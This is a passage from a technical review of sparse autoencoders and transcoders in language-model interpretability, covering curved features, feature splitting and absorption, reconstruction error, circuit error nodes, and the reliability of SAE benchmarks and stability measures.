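Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For curves such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, adding latents to the group kept improving the reconstruction well after the number of latents matched the curve's number of dimensions. These SAEs had diluted the curves, which could not be detected from their good overall scores.

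The SAE doesn't label which latents belong together, so someone has to find the groups afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing the latents' directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which estimates how much the firing of one latent raises or lowers the chance that another fires, after accounting for all the others. Latents on separate stretches of a circle hardly ever fire together, so the model gives them a strong negative link. In a comparison on nine latents from three known curves, the Ising model separated the groups clearly, but comparing directions did not.

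The test used only nine latents, and grouping latents by similarity of direction did find the weekday circle in GPT-2. The Ising method also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several features at once make the groups less distinct.

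### What each encoder assumes

The SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its design adds further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. A latent can isolate a concept only if that region can take the same shape as the concept.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Assumption | A concept it cannot isolate |
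|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU (zero below a threshold) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | A cluster that lies between others |
| TopK (keeps the $k$ largest activations) | In wedges that spread out from a point | Concepts differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions | One with many more dimensions than $k$ |
| SpaDE (compares distances to stored points) | Near its stored point | Concepts are separated by distance | One that overlaps others in distance |

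The encoding that linear probes failed to decode in the small recurrent networks illustrates the first row. In the toy version with two tokens, the hidden states for the sequences aa, ac, ca and cc lie in that order on a straight line. A flat boundary can isolate the point at either end of the line but not one in the middle, so any ReLU latent that fires on ac must also fire on aa or ca.

Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters of points at different distances from the origin, so that no straight line could separate an inner cluster from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 for the inner one. In a second experiment, with concepts of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK encoder explained 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ was larger than the concept's dimension.

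SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to avoid both problems, scored 1 on both clusters. They present it as an example of fitting an encoder to the data and don't claim it is best in general. SpaDE can also split one concept among several overly specialised latents.

### Why broad features split

SAEs also break up features that each fit the assumed form, if one feature is a special case of another. In feature splitting, a latent for mathematics may be replaced in a wider SAE by separate latents for geometry and topology. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because that word has its own latent.

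Training favours the gaps because they reduce total activation. Suppose a network represents a labrador by adding a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "labrador" direction, each with strength 1. If each direction has its own latent, a labrador activates both, for a total activation of 2. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, the dog latent can stay inactive on labradors, and the labrador latent needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ to produce the same reconstruction.

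*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, credits the general result to Chanin and colleagues and reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) similarly describes splitting as narrow latents that share the broad latent's direction and fire one at a time, so that together they contribute what the broad latent did. Neither absorption nor splitting changes the explained variance.

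Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives both effects from a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. If no small change to the activations can lower the loss, then for any two latents $d$ and $e$ whose directions are an angle $\theta$ apart,

$$1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{\text{inputs with } d \text{ off}}\; \frac{z_e}{\operatorname{mean}(z_e)}$$

where $z_e$ is the activation of $e$. If $e$ fires only while $d$ is active, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. An optimal latent therefore never turns on only while another is active. A labrador latent cannot coexist with one that fires on all dogs. The dictionary must either replace the dog latent with one for each breed or restrict it to dogs that have no latent of their own. Both solutions make the latents mutually exclusive, which satisfies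 the condition.

Splitting is therefore no evidence that a network lacks the broad concept, since the dictionary would split it anyway. Splitting also has no natural stopping point until the dictionary has one latent for every direction from the origin in which data points lie. Whenever an input activates two latents, a new latent aligned with that input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. On the circle, this would mean a separate latent for every angle in the data.

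### Testing a dictionary on new data

Dorrell also uses the condition as a diagnostic, since it can be checked from activations. Dorrell tested it on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text used in training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of frequently active latents violated the condition. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers.

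| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the condition | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.38 |

Violations also appeared when Dorrell kept the layer and changed the text. English Wikipedia produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent fires on foreign words in English text, and latents for ordinary grammatical words fire almost entirely while it is off. In French text it is active almost everywhere, so the grammatical latents fire only while it is on. Training had arranged the latents so that none was nested inside another, but the new text changed which of them fire together.

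The number of violations is a rough guide at best. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than a constant vector would, yet only three pairs fail. The test is also easy to pass, because a single input where $e$ is strongly active and $d$ is off can be enough. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

Even an optimal dictionary may not match the network's variables, and the test cannot detect tiling. For mutually exclusive latents with constant activations, Dorrell shows that the condition holds if, for every latent $k$,

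$$\sum_{j\ne k} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1$$

where $q_j$ is the share of inputs on which latent $j$ is active. Take seven weekday latents evenly spaced around a circle, each active on a share $q/7$ of inputs. Their directions cancel out, so the terms $1-\cos\theta_{kj}$ add up to 7 and the left-hand side is $q$. The latents pass however common weekdays are, as long as some inputs mention none.

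### Reading tiled latents as a group

Tiled latents can still be useful. In the ring with two active neighbours, the two activations together determine the angle exactly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can continue text that has a fixed line width. To start new lines in the right places, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

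Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of an SAE with 10 million latents and found ten latents that respond to different ranges of this count, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. When the researchers replaced the part of the model's activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line. A linear probe predicts the count with an R squared of 0.985, although the average activations don't lie along a straight line.

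Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found the mechanism through the latents, but describing it in so many fragments imposes what they call a "complexity tax".

On this reading, a label such as "35 to 55 characters" describes a range of one variable's values, and the number of latents no longer indicates how many variables the network has. Researchers also need evidence about the whole group of latents, including how they chose its members and what happens when they edit them together. Bhalla and colleagues point out that changing a single latent can push the activations off the curve, which may explain why such edits often work poorly.

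Treating the group as a smooth curve also assumes that points between the latents are meaningful in the network. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this assumption for the weekday circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Engels and colleagues had noticed that ordinary weekday activations leave gaps between neighbouring days, but that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift them towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of about the same size.

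They then moved the activations halfway to the next day and had the model predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between.

Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous variables such as colour. But if the model stores weekdays as seven separate states, then seven latents with one active at a time describe them accurately, and the smooth circle does not fit.

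## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained in Gemma and Llama activations

If an SAE explains 86% of the variance in a layer's activations, the other 14% is left in the error vectors $x-\hat{x}$. This error might consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. It might also contain structure that no sum of a few fixed directions can reproduce, which adding latents won't remove. The explained variance is the same in both cases.

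*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the reconstruction error shrank as dictionaries widened but seemed to level off above zero. Whatever this error contains is often called "dark matter", and Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked for structure in it by trying to predict the error.

### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues took 329 public SAEs from Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 texts and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested them on another 97,000. Since no model had more than 5,000 dimensions, the regressions could not memorise the examples.

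A regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Past the first few layers, neither the current token nor the model's loss predicted the size of the error nearly as well. SAEs of different widths also tended to fail on the same tokens.

A second regression predicted the error vector itself, and here the share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. This regression splits the error in two (leaving out a constant):

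$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}$$

where $B$ is the fitted matrix. If an SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, each part accounts for 7%. The linear part is not just a correction for reconstructions that come out too short. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but a correction for length would point along $x$, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity with $x$ of only about 0.5.

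In layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. All the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues extrapolate this result to dictionaries that nobody has trained, which would mean that widening the dictionary cannot reduce the error below some minimum. They concentrated on these two layers because Gemma Scope has the most SAEs there. In four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, although they had too few SAEs in those layers to be sure. A minimum error is therefore a reasonable guess for the two layers, but it has not been established for SAEs in general.

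### Missing features or misfit

An unlearned feature produces a linear error. Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular unit directions, $x=\sum_i w_i y_i$, and the dictionary contains all of them except $y_3$. The error is then

$$w_3\,y_3 = (y_3\cdot x)\,y_3$$

which is a linear function of $x$. A wider dictionary that learns $y_3$ removes it, which would explain why the linear part shrinks with width. The nonlinear part is the natural place to look for misfit. A dictionary that tiles a circle with four latents, one active at a time, leaves an error of which a linear map can predict only 18%.

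This sorting is imperfect in both directions. Activations may have a dense component, which varies along many directions at once on every input. A sum of a few latents can't rebuild such a component, even though a linear map can predict it. Engels and colleagues accept that some of it probably ends up in the linear part, which may therefore contain misfit as well as features still to be learned.

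Conversely, a nonlinear error can arise even when every feature is an ordinary direction and the dictionary has learned them all. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, with strengths that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the SAE allows only one active latent. The SAE drops whichever feature is weaker. Because this depends on comparing the two strengths, the best linear map predicts only 37.5% of the error. The error comes from the limit on active latents and would disappear if the SAE allowed two. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part falls when more latents are active, which fits this explanation at least as well as one based on curved features.

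In an appendix, they suggest that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error by getting the direction or strength of learned features slightly wrong. Some of this error could be estimation error. An SAE's encoder computes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold, so it may miss a better combination of latents in the dictionary. To test this, they kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a good combination with the same number of active latents. Their other tests compared the two parts directly.

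| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary, same number of active latents | Shrinks | Roughly constant in two middle layers |
| Gradient pursuit instead of the encoder | Shrinks slightly | Almost unchanged |
| Share left unexplained by a new SAE trained on it | 54% | 59% |
| Contribution to the loss in next-token prediction | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

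Gradient pursuit lowered the total error by only 3% to 5%, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear part of the error. The test cannot rule out estimation error altogether, because a greedy search may miss the best combination of directions and the test kept the dictionary's trained directions fixed.

The results with new SAEs are harder to interpret. The latents trained on the linear part were also about five percentage points more interpretable on an automated test in which a language model predicts when a latent fires. Both gaps are in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small. An SAE with thousands of latents can partly reconstruct almost anything, so a reconstruction figure of 59% means little without a comparison to an SAE trained on noise with the same variance.

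Engels and colleagues also found that SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part. The layer's own reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, predicted 50%, partly because the nonlinear part is defined using $\hat{x}$.

They also tested this interpretation of the split on artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so they knew which features each vector contained, and added noise before or after passing the vectors through the SAE again. Their estimates of dense and introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. When they built the vectors from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The split therefore measures something real about the error, but what each part contains depends on how closely the true features resemble an SAE's latents, which is itself in question.

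### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

The loss figures show that the model uses what the SAE leaves out. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the next-token probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations an equal distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions that mattered most to the model's predictions.

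The comparison depends on how the random directions are chosen. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, but Gurnee chose random moves without favoring any direction, so most of each move went in directions along which activations vary little. Heimersheim and Mendel tried to correct this by moving each activation towards a randomly generated one with realistic statistics. But such a move also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) showed in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this subtraction alone makes a move more disruptive.

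Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations as the direction, so that it did not depend on the original activation. Against this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked pathological. In layer 6 they changed the output about as much as the random moves did. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappears, which is a slightly stronger claim than the evidence supports. Lee and Heimersheim found that the comparison varied considerably between layers, but did not explain why.

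The errors still matter under the new baseline. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features, some with negative strengths. If an error contained real features, as its linear part may, we would expect it to disturb the model as much as such a difference does. Gurnee's measurement is still correct, but it does not show that SAEs fail in an especially damaging way.

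The length of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim found that SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations made long errors that changed the output little. A different sign of missing structure comes from moving activations. Small moves away from a real activation hardly affect the model's output, which stays on a plateau until the move gets larger. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateau around artificial activations built from SAE latents, even when they matched real ones in how many latents were active and how similar the latents' directions were.

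### Error terms in circuits

A circuit is a graph of the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour and of their effects on one another. A circuit made only of latents would omit whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead write each activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

and include the error $\epsilon(x)$ in the graph as a node of its own. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between singular and plural verbs. For each node, they estimated how much the preference for one verb form would change if the node took the value it has in a sentence with the opposite number. They kept the nodes with large effects, whether latents or errors.

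Marks and colleagues scored a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. Some of those nodes were errors, each a whole vector counted as a single node. Performance collapsed when they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing the error nodes for attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately) lowered performance less.

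In the paper's first version, from 2024, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors in Pythia accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. A small share of the variance can thus account for a large share of a behaviour. They also noticed that error nodes contributed less of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using the error nodes' share of the effect to measure an SAE's quality.

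*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an AI Safety Camp project report, traced the error nodes through the Gemma circuit. On sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", replacing the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers cut faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layer 18 or 19 to their original values brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.9. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through latents that the SAEs capture in later layers.

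The report proposes that the errors hold intermediate steps in the computation of those latents, spread over several layers. They could also hold ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older features that duplicate the main ones. A reader raised another possibility, that removing the errors makes later layers malfunction by giving them inputs unlike any they received in training. This can't fully explain the results, because swapping in errors from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the sentence. The same reader suggested repeating the experiment separately with the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors, to test whether the model uses both in the same way.

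### Completeness scores

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used error nodes in larger models at Anthropic. Its cross-layer transcoder is a sparse dictionary whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had an average error of 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence.

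To study a single prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but they would also match with a useless dictionary, because the error nodes would supply everything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for that prompt because the errors are specific to it.

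The result is an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the influence of error nodes with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from latents and input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to input tokens.

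The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets a share $e$ of its input from errors, completeness is $1-e$, but only $(1-e)^k$ of the influence remains after a path of $k$ steps. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Since completeness is almost equal, most of the difference in replacement must come from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores from the first prompt, the formula gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

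Scores from 2026 are higher, though on different models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies the same two scores to graphs built from activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. These graphs have nodes for each turn instead of each token, so they stay compact in long conversations.

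Completeness scores can also understate how much is missing. They add up the absolute sizes of the edges. Each latent has its own edge, but all the unexplained activity at one layer and token shares a single error node, so opposing effects can cancel. Suppose a node receives +5 and −4 from two latents, and +1 from an error node that combines +5 and −4 from two unlearned features. Errors then make up a tenth of the input by absolute size, but they would make up half if the graph showed the two unlearned features separately. This may partly explain why *CLT-Forge* can report 95% completeness while leaving at least a fifth of the variance unexplained.

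An error node thus shows roughly how much of the computation is missing at a particular place. It doesn't show whether the missing part is a feature that a larger dictionary would learn or a computation that doesn't fit the sparse form at all. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph didn't show why the dictionary did badly, but they suspect it was because the prompt was unlike the dictionary's training data.

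Some omissions produce no error node. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and the graph traced this answer to a latent that fires on tokens following "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, which apparently depended on attention. The completeness score doesn't reflect this gap because it counts only errors in reconstructing the MLPs.

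Changing the activations is a better test of whether the graph describes the model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in a version built from latents and errors, which matches the original exactly when nobody intervenes. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Circuits built from MLP neurons instead of learned dictionaries need no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce each MLP's output exactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, builds such circuits and finds that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on the verb task. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance. But any complete set of coordinates, even an arbitrary one, also reproduces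 the output exactly, so the absence of error is not evidence that neurons are the variables the model computes with.

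## Sparse dictionaries scored against known features and random directions

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell how much of an SAE's error comes from missing features and how much from misfit. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from features they choose and count how many an SAE finds. They can also compare an SAE's score with that of one that had little to learn because part of it, or the network it was trained on, was left at random values.

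### Three features out of 3,200

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with strengths close to 1. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so the SAEs could have learned the dictionary that generated the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

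The four designs compared were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input on their own.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and the remaining two designs about as few, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others, to imitate real models, which have many rare features. With these frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

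The feature frequencies explain much of the second result. The most common 8% of the features produce about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%, so an SAE loses little by ignoring the rest. This explanation doesn't apply when the frequencies are equal, because every feature then matters equally.

Explained variance can be high there because the dictionary is so large. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along it removes roughly a tenth of the squared length. Twenty such steps leave

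$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

A dictionary without a single true feature could therefore explain about 88% of the variance, if its active latents were chosen this carefully.

The true dictionary would reconstruct every vector exactly, given the right active latents, so the best dictionary has zero residual risk and the failure to find it is estimation error. The true directions overlap so much that, on a typical input, more than 50 inactive features would get as strong a response from the encoder as an active one, so the encoder's limits explain some of the missing variance. But TopK uses the same kind of encoder and found nearly every direction, so the other designs most likely failed in the search for the dictionary.

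Explained variance can't distinguish this failure from misfit. An SAE that covers a circle with three latents, one active at a time, also explains 71% of the variance, but in that case the problem is the form of the explanation. Someone who knows only the 71% figure can't tell whether to train the SAE differently or to stop describing the activations as sums of fixed directions.

The score also misleads in comparisons between SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.897 and 0.891. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for the first SAE and 0.49 for the second.

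### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted SAEs. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only each latent's threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen version, directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

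The comparison used explained variance and three other common scores: interpretability, sparse probing, and causal editing. To score interpretability, one language model describes a latent based on texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one attribute without changing another, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its language is French. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

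| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. None of the three baselines comes close to full training on every score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match full training by combining the best baseline result for each score. They take the interpretability and editing figures from the soft-frozen SAE and the 0.69 for probing from the frozen decoder.

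Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairer comparison for this score. Its advantage over chance (0.50) is a little over 60% of the fully trained SAE's.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $u$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is any feature perpendicular to it, the direction

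$$0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latents can therefore learn a good deal, although none can line up closely with a feature unless it happened to start near one. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which caps the similarity at about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing only to 0.68. The editing score is evidently not very sensitive to the exact directions.

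At the other two sites, the editing score is of little use for comparing SAEs. It averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained one scored 0.53. Matching scores this low is weak evidence that a baseline edits well.

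Full training also did better in their own significance tests. With three seeds per SAE, it was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training therefore improves these scores, but they are hard to interpret in isolation. How strongly an interpretability score of 0.87 supports the claim that features were learned depends on how much of that score a constrained dictionary can reach. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap to all three baselines for each score, and present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs.

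### SAEs on networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

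The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a latent, can tell whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate it, with chance at 0.5. Trained and randomised networks had similar overall scores, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues also list randomly chosen latents from the largest model. Across five layers from 0 to 16, the ten latents from the trained network average 0.92, ten from a randomised network with trained embeddings average 0.83, and ten from the control average 0.51. Ten latents are too few to measure the gap between the trained and randomised networks well, but the control's average is clearly lower than both.

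A network with random weights still turns each token into a consistent activation, so an SAE can learn latents for particular tokens. One such latent fires on the word "record" and scores 0.97. The latent's description is accurate but gives no information about what the network learned. Similarly, a linear probe can read a variable from random features.

The two kinds of network still differed in the variety of tokens that activate a latent, which Heap and colleagues measure by entropy. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks and stayed low in randomised ones. Among the listed latents from layers 12 and 16, it averaged 0.39 for the trained network and 0.05 for the randomised one. Only trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe, such as one for numbers used as identifiers in addresses and documents.

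A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays a reply from SAE researchers, who accept the result but blame part of it on the scoring pipeline. The entropy results fit that reply, since the pipeline scores a single-word latent as highly as an abstract one. Heap and colleagues claim that average interpretability scores don't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

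### How far the standard scores can be trusted

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and checked whether the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite, ranked them correctly. Sparse probing did fairly well. When the probe could use four latents to detect a single feature, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how closely the SAE matched the true features.

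With 16 latents, however, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99, although the average similarity between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy therefore stops rising long before the dictionary matches the true features. This reconciles Chanin's result with the frozen baselines, because a score can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still be high for a poor one.

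Chanin also scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. For probing with a single latent, two one-off scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, so it is weak evidence either way about whether the frozen decoder is worse. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, lowers the threshold to 0.004. Chanin favours this improvement, although even the newer version separates variants of the same design poorly.

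Two other SAEBench scores did much worse. Both measure how deleting latents affects linear probes, and with 500 latents deleted, both fell as training went on. One of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked a dictionary made of the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at its standard setting.

### Whether two runs find the same features

Reproducibility can be measured without knowing the true features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many other runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

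| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The last two rows have the same explained variance but different stability. More training improved stability only up to a point. With 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK set-up were still unstable.

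Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability should also be low for SAEs with frozen decoders. Even if two soft-frozen SAEs with different starting weights both learned as much as they could about the same feature, the two latents would have a similarity of only about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$.

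Deleting unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though four times as many unstable latents were deleted to compensate for how rarely they fire. The unstable latents are not pure noise, though, because together they occupy a region of activation space that is similar from run to run and has fewer effective dimensions than the region the stable latents occupy.

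An artificial example suggests why some SAE latents don't reappear from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 again in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane. More data would not fix this non-identifiability. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

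A stable latent can still be wrong, just as repeated distillation can return the same wrong tree. The ReLU SAEs in the table are the most stable but explain the least variance.

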